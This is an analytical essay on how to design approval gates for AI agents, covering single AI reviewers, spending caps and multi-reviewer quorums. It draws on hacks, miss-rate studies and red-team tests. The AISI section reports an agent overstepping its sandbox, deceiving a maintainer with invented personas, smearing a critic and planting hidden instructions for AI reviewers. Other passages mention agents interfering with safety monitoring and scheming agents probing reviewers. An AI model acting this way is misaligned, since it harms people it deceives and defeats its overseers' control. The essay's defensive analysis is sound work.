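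AI played only a small part in the attack. On 20 October the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more employees' computers. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that this was the only new element. The rest was a familiar mixture of deception, malicious software, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model". Segal sells protection against suspicious activity in video calls, so he has an interest in how companies interpret the incident, but Binance's own account of the steps supports his argument.

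According to the published accounts, the AI tool helped the thieves reach the approver but did not approve anything itself. The theft is therefore good evidence about making an automated system the sole approver, but almost none about whether language models make good approval decisions. Binance has since rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool, including the rules on who may use the tool.

### An agent that put pressure on a maintainer

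In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise when its security team noticed data leaving one of its machines. The institute had asked AI agents to solve a challenge on a simulated network, but one of them had gone onto the real internet and proposed a malicious change to an open-source project. Neely's example of an agent studying human reviewers came from this exercise.

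The agent wanted the maintainer to approve the change because it thought this would help it finish the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the agent invented several people to urge the maintainer to accept. The maintainer refused. SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir had warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, and that the agent then used a false account to try to discredit Demir.

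The agent also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might review the change, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI found no real-world harm from the agent's actions, but the agent had identified the potential approvers of its code, both human and AI, as obstacles and tried to influence them.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none.

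These percentages are less reliable than they look. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one agent, so they are closer to one campaign against an approver than to 19. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

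AISI also asks readers to interpret the incident with caution because the conditions were unusual. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most the models could do. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. That can't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents did the same even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

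It is also unclear whether the agent believed it was deceiving real people. In its written reasoning, which iTnews quotes, it thought it more likely than not that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI calls the picture mixed. The deception is less alarming as evidence about the agent's aims if it thought the developers were part of a test than if it knew they were real, but the maintainer had to deal with the same messages either way.

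The incident does not fit neatly among the threats described at the start. AISI attributes the agent's actions to persistence with its assigned task, not to aims of its own, and the agent was not following an outsider's instructions. This makes the incident an extreme case of the overeager agent, which normally has little interest in who reviews it. But a sufficiently persistent agent with an honest task may look for a weak reviewer if it needs approval to finish.

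Two people stopped the attempt, and AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. This counts slightly in favour of human reviewers, but this maintainer had a warning from somebody else and a single strange request to consider, a very different situation from that of a Claude Code user with approval fatigue.

The OpenAI agents mentioned earlier interfered with safety monitoring, which is a different layer of oversight, and OpenAI's October 2026 report did not establish the cause.

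### How intrusions usually begin

These cases are famous because they were large or strange, and listing famous cases will make almost any kind of attack look common. The telecoms company Verizon and the Google-owned security firm Mandiant each publish a yearly count of how intruders first get in. The 2025 editions mostly cover 2024, before AI reviewers came into wide use.

| How the intrusion began | Verizon, 2025 report | Mandiant, 2025 report |
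|---|---|---|
| Stolen or abused credentials | 22% | 16% |
| Exploited software flaw | 20% | 33% |
| Phishing (deceptive messages) | 16% | 14% |

The columns differ partly because the firms see different victims. Verizon collects breaches from many contributors and excludes errors and insider misuse from this count, while Mandiant counts cases its own investigators worked on, which tend to be serious. Neither firm has a category for attacks on an approver. In both counts, attackers usually get in through a password, an unpatched program or a misleading email.

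The table records only the first step of each intrusion, so it can't show that approvers are rarely targets. The Binance thieves, for example, would be listed under deception or malicious software because they began with those, but their target was the signing service. The figures would be the same even if most intruders were after somebody's power to approve.

Other figures suggest that most attackers do not target an approver. Verizon found ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, in 44% of the breaches it studied. An intruder who wants to lock files or copy customer records needs access to them, but usually doesn't need anyone's approval. The attackers in the four cases wanted something that only an approver could give, such as a certificate to pass for Google in a browser or a signature to move money out of a wallet. A company deciding how much to spend on its approval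 gate could therefore begin by listing the harmful actions that must pass through it.

FBI records of business email compromise complaints are the nearest thing to a count of attacks on approvers. Typically, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier and persuades an employee with authority over payments to send money. The FBI's report for 2024 lists 21,442 such complaints, about 2.5% of all internet crime complaints it received that year. They accounted for $2.77 billion, or about 17%, of the $16.6 billion in reported losses. The average loss was around $129,000, compared with $19,000 across all complaints. These proportions are rough, because some victims were private individuals, such as home buyers, and many people never report a loss. They suggest that fooling the person who can release a payment is uncommon but pays much better than most internet crime.

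The record can also understate how common these attacks are, because yearly reports can't count cases that nobody found. Investigators know about XZ Utils because Freund looked into a half-second delay, and about DigiNotar's fraudulent Google certificate because one browser checked it against an extra list. The owner of an emptied wallet can see the theft, but an attacker who secretly gains the power to approve code or vouch for websites has every reason to leave no trace.

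## The case for one strong reviewer inside fixed limits

Anthropic and OpenAI have both put a gate with a single approver in their coding agents, although the DigiNotar and Binance cases might suggest that nobody should build one. In effect, their published arguments are that a company should put its effort into one good reviewer, because it can test that reviewer, improve it and find out why it approved something. The company should also set fixed limits on what any approval can release, because even a good reviewer will sometimes be wrong.

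### One mechanism to test

An old principle supports the first half. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for security. The first, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. This is good advice for any machine, but they thought it mattered most in security because users soon notice a bug that stops a program from working, but not one that opens an unwanted way in, which they never try. Finding that kind of bug takes a deliberate search, such as reading the software line by line, which is practical only if the design is small.

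Trębacz and colleagues similarly argue that a separate model should approve actions. OpenAI trains the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, and OpenAI can evaluate, monitor and improve that decision separately.

A single reviewer also makes it easier to trace a bad decision. OpenAI (2026) says it logs the user's prompt, the approval decision and the result when it uses Codex internally. After a security alert, a second AI system reads these logs and helps the security team tell an attack from an innocent mistake.

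A language model fails this test for the same reason it fails as a reference monitor, and its instructions tend to grow. Anthropic's classifier had more than twenty default block rules in March 2026. By November, Anthropic's *Permission modes* listed more than forty kinds of action that the classifier blocks by default. Each addition may close a real gap, but the rule set is no longer small. The principle supports the fixed limits better than it supports the single reviewer, since a spending limit can be a few lines of code that anyone on the team can check.

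### A reviewer that people leave switched on

The other argument for one reviewer is that people turn off security that annoys them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in mid-2026 began with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used that bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The share with a standing rule that approved some shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even new users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20% of sessions.

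Another of the 1975 principles, psychological acceptability, covers part of the problem. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* explains that users won't set protections correctly if the way to specify them doesn't make sense to them. The Codex users who allowed every command beginning with "python" were allowing nearly anything, probably without meaning to.

Friction could matter more than accuracy. Suppose a strict reviewer misses 5% of harmful actions, but a quarter of users find it so irritating that they turn it off. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, about 29% get through (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05). A more lenient reviewer that everyone leaves on would let fewer through, even if it missed 17%.

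The assumed quarter is the weak point in this argument. Anthropic's figures show people avoiding questions, but an AI reviewer usually asks none. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that repeated false denials may lead users to disable a guardrail or grant broader permissions. That is plausible, but Anthropic's figures don't show how often it happens. The argument is also weaker where users have no choice. In OpenAI's Codex, administrators can set requirements that users cannot override, and a company that lets an agent request payments would be foolish to let its accounts staff switch the reviewer off.

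### People and auto mode on the same commands

How good an AI reviewer needs to be depends partly on how good people are at the same job. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, which ran in a test environment, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

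The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), so adding a tired human to the classifier would have stopped only those 6 more.

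Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did better. The artificial setting also probably made the testers do worse. They weren't working on their own code and lost nothing if they approved a bad command, whereas a developer with a real production database would presumably take more care. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful, but they didn't know the evaluation was about the prompts. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier, but many hard cases depend on what the user meant. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, which was the same from beginning to end.

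Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users mostly chose their own mode at the time, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the work each group was doing.

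### How often the reviewers are wrong

A reviewer that outperforms a bored human can still be weak. The vendors have published several miss rates, and outside researchers have found much higher ones. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a similar agent from Alibaba.

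| Reviewer | Harmful or unauthorised actions tested | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto mode, before and after hardening | Synthetic attacks by outside testers | 12%, then 7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Three products, tested by Yang and colleagues | Actions beyond what a vague request allowed | 54% to 93% |
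| The same three products | The same actions, with the limits stated | 8% to 26% |

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For instance, one user had said "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that helped more than it hurt.

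Auto-review caught 90.3% of OpenAI's synthetic overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections, counting only attacks that run code remotely, steal secrets or upload data. The rate drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. OpenAI says most of the extra misses were too minor to block, and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

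Yang and colleagues' rates are much worse than these, but they measure something different. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The answer key allows only the user's own files to be deleted. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so a careful person with the same information might have approved many of them. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, misses fell from 67–92% on a repeat run to 8–26%, and refusals of legitimate actions also fell.

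This supports the claim that a company can improve a single reviewer, since one added sentence produced most of the improvement. It also suggests that the improvement comes from telling the reviewer the rule, since switching to a stronger model from the same vendor did not reliably help. Trębacz and colleagues had found stronger models better at spotting both danger and the user's intent, but no model can apply a rule it hasn't been given. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, and real users would have to think of them.

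Some of the remaining mistakes look fixable. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium-risk, then approved 16 of them, usually because the effect was small or reversible. OpenAI could change how the reviewer weighs those two ratings.

A better reviewer cannot help with actions that never reach it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an earlier outside test of auto mode in which miss rates were as high as 81%, and 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope.

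### An opponent who looks for the misses

A miss rate is an average over the actions in a test. If the test resembles an overeager agent's usual mistakes, the average is a fair guide to how many will get through, because the agent isn't trying to get past the reviewer. An attacker picks actions it expects the reviewer to miss, so the reviewer can miss them more often than the average.

Suppose a reviewer approves every invoice of one unusual type, which makes up 1% of the fraudulent payments in a test, and catches all the other fraud. An agent that makes ordinary mistakes will rarely produce such an invoice, but an attacker who discovers the type will send nothing else, raising the reviewer's miss rate from 1% to 100%. The worked example represents this difference by using 0.05 for an unstudied reviewer and 0.4 for a studied one.

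A company can narrow the gap by paying someone to attack its reviewer before real attackers do. Anthropic worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

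The repair therefore went beyond the attacks that Apollo shared, which is evidence for the single-reviewer position. But the overall fall from 12% to 7% includes the shared attacks, which Anthropic could tune against. The comparison also reused attacks from before the repair. An attacker facing the stronger classifier would search for new ones, and the comparison doesn't measure how long that search would take.

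A good test score can overstate how much a reviewer contributes. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running auto mode. But with the permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, because the agents themselves resisted nearly every attack and left the reviewer almost nothing to catch.

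The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about oversight. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, although the sandbox may account for some of the drop. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so none of the tested systems faced attacks tailored to it. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

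### Limits on what an approval can release

If a determined attacker will sometimes get an approval, what that approval allows matters a great deal. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, applies this to a case much like the fraudulent payment. To reduce friction, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, and alters contracts and approves payments without setting off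 an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. One advantage of a single reviewer is a clear record of who approved what, but that record is of little use if the attacker is acting under the approver's name.

A sandbox applies least privilege by restricting where the agent can write and what it can connect to. Within OpenAI, Codex can reach expected internet addresses, is blocked from some others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Part of making a reviewer strong is sending it fewer requests. OpenAI advises customers whose reviewer receives too many mundane requests to adjust the sandbox first, "instead of teaching the reviewer to approve noisy escalations forever".

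The equivalent for purchases is a spending cap. *The Next AI Frontier* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the customer's instructions in a cryptographically signed mandate, which can include a price limit, preferred merchants and whether the purchase must be refundable. Requiring refundability also limits the damage, by making the purchase reversible. Claude Code similarly lets most edits inside a project skip review because developers can undo them with version control.

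Some actions should perhaps never be available for approval. One of the two ways to arrange this in Claude Code is a hard deny, which tells the classifier to block a category of action, such as sending private data outside the company, whatever the user wants. But the classifier still has to recognise the action, so an attacker who disguises a leak as something else can get past both the rule and the reviewer.

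The other is a deny rule in the permission settings. Anthropic recommends this for actions that must never run, because ordinary code applies the rule before consulting the classifier. Even a reviewer under the attacker's control could not approve an action that the rule matches. But such a rule is easy to word badly. It may match a command only as written and miss the same action in another form. A classifier understands more, but it can be fooled. A payment cap avoids most of this difficulty because code can compare the amount with the limit.

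An administrator also needs to know which limits are fixed. A boundary the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. A developer's own exceptions can override some of the organisation's softer rules. Anthropic documents both problems and recommends deny rules for limits that must be guaranteed.

### Capping the fraudulent payment

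In the worked example, a cap of 25 was enough to make studying the reviewer pointless. If the company caps what the reviewer can release at 20, studying it loses money, since 0.4 × 20 − 10 = −2. The attacker does better with an unprepared request, which brings in 0.05 × 20 = 1. This cap cuts the attacker's best return from 30 to 1 without any improvement to the reviewer.

However, the cap has to cover the total. If it applied only to each payment, the attacker could study the reviewer once and submit five requests for 20 each. The expected return would be 5 × 0.4 × 20 − 10 = 30, the same as before. A limit per day or per supplier would prevent that, but the attacker could try again the next day or under another false supplier. As shown earlier, an attacker who can use the same weakness at a thousand firms may still find it worthwhile to study the reviewer, even under a much lower cap.

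A delay can have the same effect as the cap. If the company held each payment for a day and its staff cancelled 80% of the fraudulent ones in that time, the attacker's returns would fall by the same proportion, again leaving a best return of 1. If staff caught only half, studying the reviewer would still bring in 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 10. The wait before Linux distributions adopted the new version of XZ Utils worked this way. A day's delay might have made a big difference at Binance too, but customers of an exchange expect to withdraw quickly.

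Legitimate payments above 20 would still need approval, most likely from a person. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. The approver would hold sole sign-off over the largest payments, which is the position that criminals exploit in business email compromise. Handling only a few requests should help them stay attentive. But even the fresh testers in Anthropic's study stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so the company would need to check the person's performance as carefully as the model's.

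### The vendors' own cautions

Anthropic and OpenAI claim less for their reviewers than this position might need. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. It warns in its current documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". It also cautions against reading the 7% from the Apollo exercise as a miss rate for real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything it expects Claude to do unprompted.

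Such warnings protect a company from blame, so they may overstate its doubts. But they are consistent with the test results, and with them the vendors are making only a fairly modest claim, that one AI reviewer is better than no reviewer or an inattentive one. A company that let auto mode release its largest payments without any other check would be going well beyond what Anthropic recommends.

OpenAI's main caution, mentioned earlier, is that Auto-review does not protect against scheming. Trębacz and colleagues write that this risk calls for other methods, such as monitoring the agent's written reasoning. Fixed limits help somewhat because they don't depend on anyone detecting the scheme. In the example, a scheming agent that had learned the reviewer's weaknesses through its ordinary work would expect to gain 0.4 × 20 = 8 under the cap, compared with 40 without it. The attack would still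 be profitable, whereas the same cap made studying the reviewer unprofitable for an outsider. A patient agent could also stay under the cap and repeat the fraud in every new period, or cause a kind of harm that nobody had thought to limit.

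## The case for requiring several approvals

A payment cap limits the damage from a bad approval, but one reviewer can still release any payment below it. A company could instead require a quorum, a set number of reviewers who must approve an action before it runs. An attacker who fooled or corrupted only one reviewer would then be unable to get the action approved.

### Two keys, two people

Saltzer and Schroeder listed this idea among their design principles in 1975 and called it separation of privilege. Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* quotes the passage, which credits R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the idea applied to computers. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys. Once they do, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it.

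The best-known case is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes it as routine in handling the weapons and adds that Russia's nuclear guards use a three-person version. The American rule requires each person to be able to notice an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. It does not apply to the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement. The officers who receive the order check only that it is genuine.

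Businesses developed a related practice called separation of duty. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that companies worry less than armies about secrets and more about fraud and error. In their example of a purchase, different employees authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. A thief in the accounts office could invent an invoice, but would also need a matching order and delivery. Each employee checks a different fact, whereas two keyholders may both be looking at the same document.

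Clark and Wilson conceded that colluding employees can defeat this control, but thought it had worked well against fraud in practice. Laboratory experiments on bribery give some reason to doubt this, because adding a second official does not always reduce corruption.

### Splitting the key itself

A rule that two people must agree depends on whatever enforces it, so an attacker who controls the code that counts approvals can falsify the count. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) offers a way to build the requirement into the key, by splitting it into shares so that it can be reconstructed only when enough of them are combined.

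If any two of three holders should be able to recover the secret, the method uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The company picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at the secret. The three holders get the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), one each. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A line can be drawn through one point and any possible secret, so a single holder learns nothing. For a quorum of k, the company uses a curve of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single point gives no hint of the secret's size either.

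Shamir compared this with physical locks. A cabinet that opens only when at least six of eleven scientists are present needs 462 padlocks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys, whereas his scheme gives each of them one point.

A company could split its payment key among three computers, each running a different reviewer and contributing its share only after that reviewer approves. An attacker who tampered with the code that carries one verdict would then be unable to release a payment. In Shamir's original scheme, the shares still have to be combined on one machine, and an attacker who controls that machine at that moment gets the whole key. Later schemes let the holders sign jointly without ever assembling the key.

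### A two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies the same principle to identifications made by certain AI systems. Under Article 14(5), as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule covers remote biometric identification, which the European Commission's *Recital 17* defines as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of searching a media archive for the faces of public figures. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

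The exception is large because the requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, and police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems. According to recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people may work for the same organisation and one may be the system's operator, so the operator and a colleague could satisfy the requirement.

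Nobody has to comply with Article 14(5) yet. An amendment that postponed the Act's high-risk rules entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of systems. Article 14(5) is a precedent for requiring two approvals, but it does not cover an agent's request to delete a branch or pay an invoice, and a second AI model would not count as one of the two people it requires.

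### The chance that enough reviewers approve

Suppose n reviewers judge a request separately, and each approves it with probability p. The chance that one particular group of j reviewers approves while all the others refuse is pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ. The number of such groups is C(n, j) = n! / (j! × (n − j)!). If the quorum is k, the action runs whenever k or more reviewers approve, so its chance of running is the sum of these terms for every j from k up to n:

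P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j = k, k + 1, …, n

Each reviewer approves a request with probability p, which is the chance of a false approval if the request is harmful and one minus the chance of a false refusal if it is good. If three reviewers decide independently, the request passes with probability 3p² − 2p³ when two must approve and p³ when all three must.

A majority rule lowers the chance of approval only when each reviewer's chance of approving is below one half. If an attacker has found a weakness that works on each reviewer 60% of the time, at least two of three will approve 64.8% of the time, which is worse than having one reviewer. Requiring unanimity always lowers the chance of approval, including for good requests.

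### The fraudulent payment under a quorum

Suppose each reviewer has the same figures as the single reviewer in the worked example: 0.4 if studied, 0.05 if not, and a cost of 10 to study. Assume for now that the reviewers make mistakes independently, and that learning one reviewer's weaknesses reveals nothing about the others.

| Approvals required | Chance of success with every reviewer studied | Attacker's best return | Good payments refused |
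|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.4 | 30 | 1% |
| Two of three | 0.352 | 5.2 | 0.03% |
| Two of two | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.99% |
| Three of three | 0.064 | 0.01 | 2.97% |

When two of three reviewers must approve, the attacker does best by studying all three, for an average return of 0.352 × 100 − 30 = 5.2. Studying only two succeeds 18.4% of the time and loses 1.6 on average, studying one loses about 6, and an unprepared request gains 0.7. When all three must approve, studying any number of reviewers loses on average. Studying all three would lose 23.6, and the best option, an unprepared request, gains about 0.01.

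Requiring approval from two of three reviewers beats using a single reviewer in both columns that matter to the company. Out of 10,000 good payments, one reviewer wrongly refuses 100, while the two-of-three rule refuses about 3, because at least two reviewers must wrongly refuse the same payment. Requiring all three to approve refuses 297. Requiring approval from both of two reviewers leaves the attacker far less than the two-of-three rule does, and a company that can tolerate about 200 refusals might reasonably prefer it.

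Most of the fall from 30 to 5.2 comes from tripling the effort of study, since the chance of success drops only from 0.4 to 0.352. The majority rule is therefore a poor defence against a scheming agent that can study its reviewers without effort, because the agent's expected payoff falls only from 40 with one reviewer to 35.2. Only unanimity reduces that payoff much, to 16 with two reviewers and 6.4 with three.

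Spreading the cost of study over many victims also weakens the defence. If 1,000 firms each required approval from the same three reviewers, an attacker who studied the three once and tried each firm once would expect to make 0.064 × 100 × 1,000 − 30 = 6,370. This is still less than a sixth of what the attacker would make if each firm relied on one reviewer. Repeated attempts at one firm similarly weaken the defence. If the verdicts are independent, studying all three reviewers becomes profitable once the attacker can submit the payment six times, so a quorum needs a limit on retries as much as a single reviewer does.

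Adding reviewers without requiring more approvals makes the gate weaker. If the company still required two approvals but accepted them from any of five reviewers, an attacker who studied all five would succeed 66% of the time and have an expected return of about 16.3, three times the return when two of three reviewers must approve. A software project can weaken its gate this way when it adds maintainers and never revisits the number of approvals it requires.

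Ordinary code, not a model, should count the votes. In GitHub's November update, three reviewer models examine a code change and another model combines their findings. This may well catch more bugs, but if the combined verdict counted as an approval, an attacker would need to mislead only the model that writes it.

### Who could have stopped it

People sometimes object that a quorum lets everybody blame somebody else. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, turn this concern into a property a designer can check. They count a participant as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point before the outcome, that participant had a strategy that would have prevented any harm, whatever everyone else did. A process has k-oversight if every harmful outcome it can reach has at least k responsible participants.

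In one example, six factories take turns dumping a load of waste into one of three lakes. Each factory borders two lakes and each lake borders four factories. The fish in a lake die only if all four of its factories use it. A single AI agent deciding for all six could always spread the waste evenly, so it alone would be responsible if any fish died.

Suppose the owner replaces it with three agents. Red decides for factories 1 and 4, Amber for 2 and 5, and Green for 3 and 6. If factories 1 to 3 use three different lakes, the fish are already safe, because only two of the remaining factories border each lake, so no lake can collect more than three loads. Otherwise, two of those early loads are in the same lake, and only that lake is still in danger. Two of the remaining factories border it, and different agents decide for them. Either agent can save the fish by choosing its factory's other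 lake. If the fish die, both agents could have prevented it, so the arrangement has two-oversight.

Two agents would have been enough. If one decides for factories 1 to 3 and the other for factories 4 to 6, each can guarantee the fish's survival by putting one load in each lake. Mohsen and Naumov prove more generally that whenever some division of the decisions gives k-oversight, a division among exactly k agents does too. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists.

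Their definition, applied only to the reviewers of the payment, gives different results under two approval rules. If two reviewers must both approve, either could have blocked a fraudulent payment by refusing, so both are responsible for it. Now suppose three reviewers vote in turn, two approvals are enough, and the first two approve. Neither of them could have guaranteed safety by refusing, because the other two might still have approved the payment. The third votes after the outcome is settled. No reviewer is therefore responsible, which Mohsen and Naumov call a responsibility gap. The two-of-three rule allows this gap, but it also lets the company outvote one mistaken refusal.

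Mohsen and Naumov present two-oversight as a defence against one rogue agent, and (k + 1)-oversight as a defence against k agents that collude. Each ensures that some honest participant could have prevented the harm, but not that the participant would have done so. A strategy in their model specifies a choice for each point the process can reach, so participants need to know which point they have reached, and the signers at Bybit did not know this.

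### The Bybit theft

Bybit is a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. On 21 February 2025, its staff set out to make a routine transfer from a cold wallet, which holds funds in reserve, to a wallet for everyday withdrawals. Several people had to sign the transfer. They used a web page run by Safe, whose software managed the wallet, and the page showed an ordinary transfer to the right address. They signed, and the chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last.

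The page the signers saw was false. The request they actually signed gave control of the wallet to thieves, who took about 400,000 ether, worth around $1.5 billion. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time. Five days later, the FBI blamed North Korea.

Investigators found that the attackers had got in through a Safe developer's computer and altered the page in a way that affected only Bybit. The attackers restored the original within minutes of the theft. Each signer had also confirmed the request on a separate hardware device, which received the real transaction but displayed it in a form that people can't easily read, so in practice all the signers relied on the page.

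Bybit's quorum protected it against some attacks. A thief who stole one signer's device or bribed one signer would have got nothing. The thieves fooled all the signers at once because the signers shared a source of information, so adding more signers who looked at the same page would not have helped.

Requiring three approvals can protect much less when all three reviewers rely on the same record. In the worked example, suppose an attacker can spend 30, the cost of studying three reviewers, on trying to falsify the invoice record they all read. If this works 40% of the time and every reviewer then approves, the attacker's expected return is 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10. The three-of-three rule had reduced the best return to almost nothing, but the shared record raises it to a third of what it was with a single reviewer.

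Signers therefore need separate evidence as well as separate votes. Clark and Wilson's purchase already has this feature. For the AI agent's payment, one reviewer could read the invoice, another could compare the bank account with the one the supplier registered, and a third could check the warehouse's records for a delivery. An attacker would have to falsify all three. But each reviewer would know less about the payment as a whole, and a late warehouse entry would block a legitimate payment.

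Text planted in a web page could reach OpenAI's Auto-review directly but not Claude Code's classifier, so a gate that required approval from both kinds of reviewer would be harder to fool with a single trick. Reviewers that see different evidence may still misjudge the same action, though, because AI models often make the same mistakes even when different companies build them.

### Can extra reviewers make things worse?

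After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could make the sites less secure.

One reason is that an extra component can bring down all the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of an aircraft whose engines sometimes fail by catching fire and destroying the rest. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures caused such fires. If each engine failed on 10% of flights, a rate far above that of any real engine, an aircraft would be lost on 10% of flights with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. The third engine makes the aircraft less safe because the added risk of fire outweighs the benefit of another spare. Boeing used this type of analysis when it chose two engines for the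 777.

A reviewer that wrongly approves a payment is less dangerous than a burning engine because, when approval must be unanimous, its mistake cannot force the others to approve. The analogy is closer if reviewers can see each other's verdicts, or if each new reviewer has its own access to the payment system. Sagan's guards were a risk because they had access of this kind and any of them might be working for the attackers. Bunn replied that a larger force can also contain a traitor better. It has enough people to apply the two-person rule to critical tasks, and one traitor among twenty guards matters much less than one among five.

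Sagan also expected guards to free-ride, as in Varian's model, when they know that others are checking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the fault got through partly because there were so many reviewers, but it may simply have been hard to see.

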